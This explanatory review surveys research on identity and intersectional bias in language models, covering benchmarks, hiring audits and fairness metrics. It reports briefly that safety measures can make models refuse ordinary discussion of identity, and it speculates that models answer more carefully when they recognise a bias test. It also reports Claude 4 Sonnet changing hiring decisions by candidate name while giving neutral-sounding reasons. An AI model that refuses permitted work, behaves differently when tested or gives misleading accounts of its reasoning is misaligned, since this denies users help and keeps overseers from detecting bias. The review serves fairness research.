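ComFair, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that included the placebo word "standing", tests more recent models and far more combinations. Zhang and colleagues started with 22,763 existing test items, each about one attribute, and used GPT-5.2 to add words for age, gender or race. This produced 479,066 new items, each linked to its original. They cover four tasks: recognising a biased statement, selecting the less biased answer, continuing a text and replying in a conversation.

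The ten models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025. The researchers ran each item once at temperature zero.

In the selection task, the researchers add the same word to the descriptions of both people, so a question about a man and a woman becomes one about an Asian man and an Asian woman. The two people still differ only in gender, which lets the task test whether a model's answer to a gender question depends on race. But the scores record only whether answers are right, not whether the mistakes favor men or women, so they can't be used to calculate the gender gaps needed for an interaction contrast.

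For recognition and selection, the researchers calculate two rates:

new-error rate = (right answers that become wrong) / (answers originally right)

correction rate = (wrong answers that become right) / (answers originally wrong)

These rates can show changes that cancel out in the overall score. Adding "White" to gender items in the recognition task moved the F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B only from 0.560 to 0.562, but 21% of its right answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became right. The F1 score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more, falling from 0.471 to 0.353 with "White" and rising to 0.641 with "Black".

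Neither rate proves that identity caused the changes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any item correctly, whatever race the item mentions. In two independent attempts, 40% of its right answers would become wrong and 60% of its wrong answers would become right. A temperature of zero removes most random sampling, but a small change in wording can still change an uncertain model's answer. The researchers also needed new-error and correction rates for placebo words.

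In the selection task, most models were nearly perfect and few answers changed. GPT-5-mini started with an F1 score of 0.988, so its correction rates of 67% for "Black" and 100% for "White" are probably based on about three answers. In the separate placebo experiment, "Black" raised GPT-5-mini's F1 on selection by 0.201. F1 can't exceed 1, so that experiment must have used different items or a different task.

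#### How much the rankings changed

Companies use benchmarks to choose between models, so Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the extra words changed the ranking. They conclude that rankings often became unstable, but the rankings look more stable than that in their published scores for gender combined with race.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 16 comparisons of model rankings before and after adding "White", "Black", "male" or "female" in the four tasks, the correlations ranged from about 0.83 to 0.99. The lowest came from adding "Black" in the selection task, where DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner fell from fourth place to eighth. Its F1 score changed by only 0.012, but the top nine models were within 0.07 of each other. Combinations with age or with several attributes may have changed the rankings more.

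#### Whether the judges agreed

Because continuations and conversations have no single right answer, GPT-5.2 scored the models' texts for bias from 0 to 100, and people scored a sample of them. The continuation prompts already contained a harmful stereotype, which the model could repeat or resist.

GPT-5.2 and the human judges agreed on whether an added word raised or lowered the bias score in 35 of 40 cases. A second AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2 in 32 of 40. But GPT-5.2 found an increase in 32 of the 40 cases, so a judge that always answered "increase" would have agreed with it just as often.

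Agreement between the judges depends heavily on which word is added. Adding "White" to a gender prompt raised the bias scores of all ten models according to both GPT-5.2 and the human judges, and DeepSeek's scores rose for all six models with published results. When "Black" was added, GPT-5.2's scores rose for four of those six models, while DeepSeek's fell for all six. Whether mentioning a Black person appears to make these models' texts more or less biased therefore depends on the judge.

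### A model that never changes its answer

Qwen3-8B appears to be the most consistent model in ComFair's recognition task. Adding "White" or "Black" to the gender items changed none of its answers. Its F1 score of 0.891 was also the highest of the ten models.

A model could get this result by calling every statement biased. Suppose that a proportion p of the statements really are biased. The model finds all of them, and its only errors are the remaining 1 − p, so

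F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

When p is 0.80, the F1 score is 0.89. A high F1 score and a flip rate of zero would then not be evidence of fairness, because the model gives every statement the same label.

The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat suggest that this is what happened. Its score rose from 0.855 to exactly 0.891 with either word, and it made no new errors. If it had already called every unbiased statement biased, and after the change called everything biased, the formula predicts that it would correct about 22% of its original errors. The published rates are 21% for "Black" and 25% for "White". Two different models are unlikely to reach the same score and fit this prediction so well through careful judgement.

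Counts of each model's "biased" and "not biased" answers would show whether it always answered "biased". So would its accuracy on the unbiased statements alone, which would be zero if it did. Averaging the accuracy on biased and unbiased statements would give such a model 50%, the same as guessing.

Qwen3-8B's results also show a flaw in the comparison. When the researchers added "female" to the race items, none of the model's paired answers changed, but its F1 score rose from 0.863 to 0.886. The score could not have risen if both sets contained the same pairs. For a model that always gives the same answer, F1 depends only on the share of biased statements, so that share must differ between the two sets. This may also explain some of the changes reported for other models on the race items.

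A model that always gives the same answer can look fair on other tests too. A résumé screener that gives everyone 80 points has no gap between any groups, and a model that always answers "can't tell" gets a perfect score on BBQ's ambiguous questions. Testers can catch this by including items that should change the answer, such as a stronger résumé or a passage with the missing information.

### Where the results agree and conflict

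Economic status stands out in both WinoIdentity and BBQ. It produced a larger confidence gap than race in four of the five models tested with WinoIdentity, and all six models in the BBQ study were less accurate when the answer contradicted a stereotype about race and economic status. The two tests share no models and score answers differently, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. ComFair includes items about economic status, but its detailed scores cover only gender and race. Few résumé audits test economic status directly, although names may signal it.

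"White" was also not a neutral marker in these studies. It lowered the confidence of most models tested with WinoIdentity, raised the bias scores of continuations in ComFair, and led to unfavourable sentiment labels in the study by Kohankhaki and colleagues. A tester who treats white people as the baseline may therefore misjudge every other group.

The findings conflict mainly over Black men and Black women. Black men did worst in the audits by An and colleagues and by Wilson and Caliskan, even though Black women belong to two groups that usually face discrimination. In WinoIdentity's "mechanic" example, by contrast, a second marginalised identity made the model less likely to accept a woman in the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found effects that varied with the model, the type of résumé and the group.

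These results may all be correct for their own tasks. Stereotypes that link Black men with crime may affect a hiring model, while the answer to a pronoun puzzle about a mechanic depends on who usually does that job. Differences in training also matter, since GPT-3.5-turbo and most later chat models lean in opposite directions on both race and gender. A finding about Black women from one model and task is therefore a poor guide to another model, even when the direction of the bias seems obvious.

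## Finding identities that the test list leaves out

Each of these combined tests started from a list of groups, so a bias against anyone missing from the list could not appear in the results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) illustrates the risk with factorial surveys, which ask for ratings of fictional people while varying several of their attributes. In one task, both human participants and language models rated cis women (women who are not transgender) higher than cis men, and rated transgender men and women significantly lower than cis men. A test that listed only "man" and "woman" would have found the preference for women but missed the lower ratings of transgender people.

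A group can go untested in several ways:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The list has no term for the group | A gender test that uses only "he" and "she" leaves out many non-binary people |
| The list uses a term that most members reject | "Latinx" for Hispanic Americans |
| The category matters mainly in one part of the world | Caste |
| People express the identity without a label | A résumé mentions a language or hobby common in one community |
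| The tester discards the combination as implausible | "A pregnant man" |

When a test uses a term that a group's members reject, the problem is easy to overlook because the group seems to be in the results. ComFair uses "Latinx" as one of its five racial markers, but a 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that only about 4% of Hispanic adults in the United States used that word for themselves. A model may have learned the word mostly from text by people who don't use it for themselves, so its output for "a Latinx applicant" may differ from its output for "a Latina applicant" or "a Mexican American applicant".

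### How testers choose the groups

Khan and colleagues chose groups for WinoIdentity that are well represented in the United States. That suits a test of American software, but it leaves out identities that matter elsewhere. WinoIdentity also leaves out people who use neither "he" nor "she".

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) divides applicants into four racial and ethnic groups and acknowledges that this is a simplification. It also discloses that its two authors work for a Japanese company that makes hiring technology, and that neither belongs to the non-white American groups they studied. This shows readers who chose the categories, but it doesn't add the identities that the categories leave out.

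Existing test sets vary widely in coverage. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, checked six sets of English prompts for coverage of twelve attributes, including age, class, disability and nationality. Regard covered three, BOLD five and ToxiGen six. The researchers observed that studies most often measure bias for a single attribute, usually binary gender.

Even a listed group may receive little testing. Of the 11,745 original items in ComFair's recognition task, 2,694 are about economic status and 2,468 about race, but only 477 are about religion and 322 about sexual orientation. If a model's accuracy on the sexual orientation items fell from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.1 percentage points. Reporting accuracy separately for each attribute would reveal the drop.

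### A filter that could remove transgender people

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to screen ComFair's new items. They instructed the model to be strict and to reject any text with "biologically impossible attributes" or "logically impossible gender-role / kinship combinations". Some rejections are sensible, such as that of a sentence about promoting a "child female employee".

The same rules could remove phrases that describe real people. A strict checker might reject "the pregnant male employee" as biologically impossible, although some transgender men become pregnant. It might also reject "the female father" as a contradiction, although some transgender women remain "Dad" to their children. These errors would make the test less able to detect bias against people whom models may already handle badly.

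ComFair also adds only two gender words, "female" and "male", so transgender and non-binary people can appear in its expanded items only if the original item mentioned them.

The published checks can't show whether the filter removed valid items. Two experts reviewed a random 10% of the items that had passed, and Zhang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed 93.5% as sound. This review could catch bad items that the filter had let through, but it included none of the rejected items. The paper also doesn't give the number of rejected items or the reasons for rejecting them.

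A tester can check a filter like this by giving it a few dozen valid sentences about transgender people and counting the rejections. Transgender reviewers could also read a sample of the discarded items. A narrower rule would help too, such as rejecting a sentence only when it contradicts another part of the same text.

### Larger vocabularies

The most direct remedy is a longer list, such as HolisticBias, which Smith and colleagues published in 2022 with nearly 600 descriptive terms covering 13 attributes. Experts and members of the communities concerned helped to choose the terms, and the researchers flagged some that community members dislike or disagree about. Combining the terms with nouns and templates produced more than 450,000 sentences. The paper's title begins with "I'm sorry to hear that", an example of the pity a chatbot can express when someone merely mentions an identity.

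Esiobu and colleagues used a later version, with more than 700 terms, to expand Regard. The original set has 60 prompts for a model to continue, such as "The woman worked as". The expanded set has 214,460 prompts, including "The Catholic grandmother worked as", and covers eleven of the twelve attributes. The team tested five families of older models that had not been trained with human feedback.

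The longer list changed which model looked more biased. The bias score is the percentage of groups that count as badly treated:

| Model | Regard, 60 prompts | Expanded set, 214,460 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 50.0% | 84.5% |
| BLOOM 3B | 83.3% | 63.3% |

Every Regard score is a multiple of one sixth, so Regard appears to have only six groups, and the two models' scores differ by just two groups. The scoring method is a bigger problem. For each group, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of negative continuations, and they counted the group as badly treated if the upper end of the interval was above the average for all prompts.

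If a model treats every group alike, about 95% of the intervals will include the average, and roughly half of the rest will lie entirely above it. The score counts both, so it will be about 97.5%, close to the worst possible result. OPT-175B's high score on the long list could therefore mean that it treated groups more equally than BLOOM did. Counting only groups whose whole interval lies above the average, and correcting for testing more than 700 terms, would fix this.

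### Tests written with the people concerned

A tester can't learn which stereotypes to look for from a longer list of names. Felkner and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by building WinoQueer from a survey of LGBTQ+ people about the prejudices they face. They turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person, and the second applies it to a straight or cisgender person. The score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns the first sentence a higher probability.

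Most of the models showed considerable bias. Further training on text about LGBTQ+ people reduced it somewhat, and social media posts by community members worked better than news articles about them. The survey is a stronger basis for the test than a researcher's guesses, but it covers only the experiences of the people who answered. The paired sentences also name both groups explicitly, so markedness could still affect the scores.

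Equal treatment is not always the right standard for the groups a tester adds. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* separates questions where a patient's identity should make no difference from those where it might. The first type includes whether transfeminine people are more likely to have a particular personality disorder. The second includes how to treat hair loss in a transgender woman, whose identity could affect the best treatment. A flip rate would count a justified change in the hair-loss answer as bias.

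### Pronouns other than "he" and "she"

Some non-binary people use singular "they", and others use neopronouns such as "xe" or "ze". *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models could fill a gap in a sentence with a person's pronouns. The models chose the right neopronoun less than a tenth of the time and the right form of "they" about a third of the time, even though the prompt had stated the person's pronouns. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped.

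*Tokenization Matters*, by Ovalle and colleagues, traces part of the problem to how models split text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that they process. A common pronoun such as "her" is usually one token, but a tokenizer may split a rare pronoun into several. Changing how the model split these rare pronouns and adapting its existing knowledge of pronouns raised accuracy from 14.1% to 58.4%.

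Developers could easily misinterpret this kind of failure in an identity probe. A model that scores a reference letter lower when the letter contains "xe" may associate non-binary people with poor work, or it may process an unfamiliar word badly. The applicant loses out either way, but the two causes need different fixes. Comparing "xe" with an invented pronoun of similar length would help separate them.

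### Tests for other countries and languages

Khandelwal and colleagues built Indian-BhED, a set of sentences about caste and religion in India. Most of the models they tested showed a stronger bias toward the stereotyped versions of these sentences than in American-style tests of gender and race. For caste, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 favored the stereotyped sentence 63% to 79% of the time. These models are old, but the comparison shows how a model can look much fairer on the attributes its developers usually test.

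A list made for one region also has gaps. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring South Asian Biases in Large Language Models*, argue that much of the earlier work on the region focused on caste and neglected marital status and children. They combined two religions, two genders, four marital statuses and three family sizes into 48 identities, but left out caste. They had an older model, mT0-xxl, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies and values in ten South Asian languages.

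The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words that South Asian research associates with expectations about marriage, religion and family. In to-do lists in the northern, or Indo-Aryan, languages, the average bias score was 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men. The word "isolate" stood out in texts about single Muslim mothers, a pattern that separate tests of religion and marital status could miss.

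In those to-do lists, Hindus scored higher than Muslims (0.202 against 0.153), although earlier studies in English had found more bias against Muslims. These results may not conflict, because the word list includes favourable terms as well as insults. The score therefore measures how closely a text follows social expectations, whether or not it is hostile. For example, the model often linked Hindu women with "housewife", which would raise their score. A test of hostility could still find that Muslims fare worse.

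Work in Arabic has focused on names and other cultural cues. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous and colleagues collected 628 naturally occurring Arabic prompts and more than 20,000 names, foods, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. They found that models favoured Western items even when the Arabic text called for Arab ones. Translating an American template into Arabic would not test for this, because the template reflects American cultural assumptions.

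*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) shows how to test an identity without naming it. It takes anonymised résumés and adds details that readers in Singapore associate with a particular ethnicity and gender, using categories based on the country's census. Each of 18 models then chooses between a résumé with these details and a neutral one with the same qualifications. A fair model should choose each résumé half the time.

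The details come from deliberately crude stereotypes, so the test only shows how models treat people who display those signs, which many members of the group don't. If a model picks every group's résumé over the neutral one 60% of the time, it may just be rating more detailed résumés higher. A difference between two groups' rates is stronger evidence of bias.

### Letting the model choose the identity

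Testers can also leave identity out of the prompt and see whom the model writes about. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) call these "laissez-faire" prompts. They collected 500,000 texts from five models of the time, using 100 prompts about everyday life in the United States. If divided evenly, that is 1,000 texts per prompt from each model. The researchers inferred characters' race from their names and their gender from pronouns and similar words. They then compared each group's share of the characters with its share of the population:

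representation ratio = (share of characters) / (share of population)

If a group makes up 1% of the population but only 0.1% of the characters, its representation ratio is 0.1. Shieh and colleagues found that Native American and Pacific Islander names were almost absent. They also calculated ratios for non-heterosexual couples, whom a story can identify through the two characters' pronouns without stating their sexuality.

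Half of the prompts included a more powerful character and a less powerful one, such as a successful student who helps a struggling classmate. Names associated with some minority groups appeared hundreds or thousands of times more often in the less powerful role. A template that assigned both roles in advance could not have revealed this pattern.

The study infers race from names, which is a limitation because many Native Americans have names that are also common among white people. The near-absence of distinctive names shows that the models rarely used names to mark characters as Native American. Some characters called James or Sarah could still have been meant to be Native American, though it may not make sense to say that a model intends an identity it doesn't state.

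Other studies of generated text have found similar gaps. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* describes an analysis showing that LGBTQIA+ and Indigenous people seldom appeared in AI-written training cases about older patients. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that dominant identities were often the default in model-written stories in Swedish and English. Asking for other identities doesn't always help, because safety measures can treat discussion of identity as inappropriate.

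#### StereoTales

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) gave the models less freedom. Each prompt fixes one attribute of the main character, such as "a non-binary person", and the model invents the rest. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations gives 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. The researchers gave these prompts to 23 recent models and used three other models to extract 19 attributes of the main character from every story.

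They measured the strength of an association as lift:

lift = P(second attribute, given the first) / P(second attribute)

Non-binary characters worked in the arts about 2.9 times as often as characters in general, and this link appeared in all 23 models. Twelve models associated Jewish characters with business, finance or law. The analysis of all languages together found 784 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated 118 of them as harmful stereotypes.

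A test in English would miss many of the harmful associations. About half of the associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

Requiring a lift of 2 also hides some stereotypes. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its main characters women. If that share also held for stories about people's jobs, the lift for women among administrative assistants could be at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, even if every assistant were a woman. The cut-off therefore makes stereotypes about uncommon identities easier to detect than those about common ones.

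StereoTales still depends on a list, because the extracting models can record only the attributes the researchers defined. The 19 attributes include geographic origin but not race or caste, so the Hindi stories could contain many caste stereotypes without affecting the results. The British raters, about 90% of them white, may also have missed insults that readers in other countries would recognise.

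In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu extract the ideas that a model associates with an identity from the model's writing, without a prepared list of stereotypes. A tester could use their method to find unexpected associations, but still has to decide which identities to compare.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

Even a complete list of existing groups and prejudices would not cover biases that a model forms while it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. A model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city and fills 40 jobs, one at a time, in 20 occupations ranging from doctor and lawyer to cashier and janitor. For each job, it chooses among four applicants, one from each group.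 It then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so.

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) tested 15 models in a hiring game where every group was equally likely to succeed in every job. The models soon began to reserve different kinds of work for different groups, and they did this more than human players did. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most. Within a family, newer and larger models tended to separate them more than older, smaller ones.

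The likely cause is too little exploration. Suppose a model hires a Tufa doctor, the hire succeeds, and the model keeps choosing Tufa applicants for similar jobs until one fails. Hires in the standard game succeed 90% of the time, so the model will make an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 hires before it tries another group, which is about the number of jobs of each kind in the whole game. The model loses no points this way, but it never learns that the other groups are just as good.

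If hires succeed only 10% of the time, the same strategy switches groups after an average of 1.1 hires. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a low success rate made GPT-4o's choices nearly as even as random ones. With more realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o separated the groups again.

General instructions to be fair had a limited effect, but a bonus for variety worked much better. For each hire, the model earned an extra 1 / (1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that kind of job. It therefore earned one extra point for the first Tufa it hired for a kind of job, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. Gemini remained biased, but almost all the other models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would.

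An ordinary identity probe would probably miss this bias, because a fresh prompt contains no history that would lead the model to treat the Tufa differently. Averaging over many games could also hide it, because early luck may mean the Tufa end up as doctors in one game and janitors in another. The tester has to measure how unevenly jobs are divided within each game before averaging.

The game gives the model little information besides the group names, which makes stereotyping more likely. In a similar task about where to resettle refugees, adding each person's age and education considerably reduced the separation between ethnic groups for most models. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it less. Real hiring software usually has a full résumé, so stereotyping may be weaker there, but a system that retains the results of its past decisions could still develop stereotypes.

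### What wider coverage costs

A longer list spreads the same number of prompts over more groups. Suppose a tester has 10,000 prompts and scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 10 groups, each group's average score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. With 700 groups, each group gets only about 14 prompts, and the standard error rises to about 4 points, so a serious bias could look like noise.

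Rare terms are also harder to compare fairly. "Two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender or sexuality, is less common in most text than "gay" and may be split into more tokens. Some terms appear mostly in medical writing and others mostly in activism, so they differ in tone. Finding suitable placebo words for 700 terms would be very difficult.

With free prompts, the tester doesn't have to choose identity terms but loses the counterfactual pair. Two stories about different characters also differ in plot, setting and mood, so the tester can't attribute a difference in tone to identity alone. Studying a small group also takes many stories. If one character in 1,000 belongs to the group, a tester needs about 100,000 stories to collect 100 examples. StereoTales reduces that number by fixing one attribute, but this requires deciding in advance which attributes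 matter.

The methods work best in sequence. A tester can first use free prompts and conversations with the people affected to find missing groups and likely stereotypes, then write new controlled templates for a manageable number of them. For example, if non-binary characters in the generated stories repeatedly work in the arts, the tester can submit applications for engineering jobs that differ only in whether the applicant is non-binary.

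## Checking probe results against realistic use

A short template can give a precise result for a kind of prompt that few people send. Chatbot users ask for stories, letters and advice, and employers give hiring software whole applications and details of the company. A tester therefore needs to know whether a template result holds for these uses.

### Short tests and longer texts

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard test of gender stereotypes about occupations with three longer writing tasks. The standard test comes from BIG-bench, a public collection of benchmarks. It gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and female ones ("she", "her", "girl"). In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile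 of an imaginary accountant for product designers to use, or a paragraph about an accountant for an English learner to read.

All four tasks covered the same 40 occupations, half of them mostly female and half mostly male. For each longer task, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation, depending on the model, and used the pronouns to decide whether a text was about a man or a woman. If m is the share of male results for an occupation and f the share of female results, the three scores are

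neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (share that fits the occupation's majority gender − share that doesn't)

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1 for neutrality and 1 for stereotype, but 0 for skew, because its results for men and women balance out.

Seven models took every test: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all now old. The table shows the rank correlations between the standard test and each longer task:

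| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The model that looked least biased on the standard test was not the least biased on the longer task in any of the nine comparisons. Picking a model at random would give nine mismatches about 25% of the time, so the standard test was no better than guessing, though not clearly worse.

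Seven models are too few to settle the question. With that many, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Lum and colleagues also counted the model with the lowest skew as the least biased, even when the skew was negative. By that rule, a model that made every character a woman would rank as less biased than one that balanced men and women. The rule affects which model counts as "least biased" but not the correlations.

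Results on the longer tasks didn't predict each other either. With GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B added, the average correlations between pairs of longer tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A school that wants a model for English exercises would learn little from a test based on bedtime stories, even though both tasks are realistic.

Poor wording doesn't seem to explain why the short test failed to predict the results for longer texts. Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of the standard prompt on the Llama 2 models, and averaging over them didn't improve the test enough to predict those results. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, they used WinoBias sentences for the stereotype comparison and reached the same conclusion.

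Strictly, these tests aren't identity probes, because they give the model an occupation and measure the gender it supplies, rather than specifying the gender and measuring the response. The study is a good reason to distrust short prompts, but it doesn't show how well counterfactual pairs predict a model's behaviour in use.

Developers have nevertheless relied on short tests when presenting new models. Lum and colleagues note that Google tested Flan-PaLM and Anthropic tested Claude on BBQ in 2022 and 2023, and that both companies described a lower bias score as an improvement over earlier models. Parts of BBQ have since become too easy to be very informative, because most of the models Boufaied and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on its ambiguous questions about race and gender.

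### Adding an employer to a hiring prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept the counterfactual pair and made the rest of the prompt more realistic. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, used names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over all four.

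The simple prompts contained little else. The realistic ones added a company's name and location and a description of its culture from the public careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, the racial gap came and went:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
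| Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Meta's details, reasoning, top 10% only | The gap returned |

The Claude model was Claude 4 Sonnet in every row except the last. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that row because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the 10% rule.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Among the open models, Mistral Small 24B's gap changed most, from 2 points with the simple prompt to 11 with Meta's details. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with some individual instructions.

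The company details must have changed how strongly the models responded to the names, as rewording a template does. But a tester who only rewords the question would not think to paste in a careers page.

One possible cause of the gap was the praise for diversity on Meta's page, but gaps of a similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases. Models may also recognise a bare prompt with a warning about discrimination as a bias test and answer more carefully, though the experiment can't confirm this. Reasoning before the answer removed the gap even when the prompt contained Meta's details, so realism alone doesn't bring the bias back. The instruction against bias may also have less effect in a longer prompt. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these explanations, much as a placebo word does in a short template.

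Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the gaps. The researchers searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. It changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, each time giving a neutral-sounding reason. Someone reviewing a single decision would have seen nothing wrong, which is a strong argument for testing in pairs.

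#### Removing the gap inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers first ran each model on simple prompts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction associated with race or gender. They then shifted every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

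v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the position of the midpoint. The part of v at right angles to u stays the same, so the model keeps most of its other information about the candidate.

This method reduced the gaps in the four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, signaled race (Howard and Morehouse versus Georgetown and Emory). Mistral and Gemma 2 lost less than half a point on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, while the two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model can't use the method, because it requires access to the model's activations.

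The realistic prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study compared Black candidates with white candidates and women with men, but did not test combinations of race and gender. Black men could therefore face a penalty, like the one An and colleagues found, even if Black candidates had an advantage on average.

### Changing the user's name in real conversations

Testers can use real users' prompts instead of inventing their own. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took about 1.1 million English prompts from paying subscribers, removed personal information, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message of each conversation because later messages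 depend on the chatbot's earlier answers.

The test covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and 66 common tasks such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The chatbot was helping users rather than judging applicants like a résumé screener, so the test measured whether it served users with different names differently.

#### Separating stereotypes from chance

One prompt in the study asked for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If a user called Ashley gets ideas for teaching children and a user called Anthony gets ideas for circuits, the pair looks like a gender stereotype. But the model might choose between the two meanings at random for everyone. If it chose each meaning half the time, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 25% would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted one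 rate from the other:

net rate = (share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype) − (share that reverse it)

The researchers had GPT-4o judge the pairs without telling it which answer went to which user. When they had included that information, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. In four of the models, reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, reduced bias by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 on the tasks compared.

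The ECE prompt also shows that results from real prompts, like those from templates, can depend on exact wording. Changing "5" to "some" in the request for projects removed the difference between the responses for the two names. Such accidents should largely average out over a million prompts, which is a major advantage over a few dozen templates.

#### Gender gaps within racial groups

The names also let the researchers compare women and men within each of four racial groups. Harmful gender stereotypes were most common with white-sounding names and least common with Asian-sounding ones. However, the choice of names could explain this difference if the Asian-sounding ones signalled gender less clearly to the models.

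The results for race are less certain than those for gender because GPT-4o was a weaker judge of them. The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.86 for gender, but 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The researchers concluded that judge models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. But the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, so a different judge might have given different results.

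Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing the name leaves the user's own words in place. People from different groups may write in different styles or ask about different things. If a chatbot gives worse answers to prompts in one of those styles, both versions of the prompt get the worse answer and the comparison shows no gap.

### Four million applications to real jobs

Records of actual decisions include all such differences. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The hiring company pymetrics screened all of these applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

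Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The program gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at them, since an average position attracted 2,404 applications.

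The researchers measured adverse impact, a term from American employment law for a selection process that passes one group at a much lower rate than another. They used the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

A group's recommendation rate counts as adverse impact if it is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. With all applications pooled, the program recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, so the pooled figures show no adverse impact by this test.

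Position by position, the results look different:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures are corrected for testing many positions. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 1.9% against white applicants. The corrected figure for white applicants was 0.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining findings of adverse impact.

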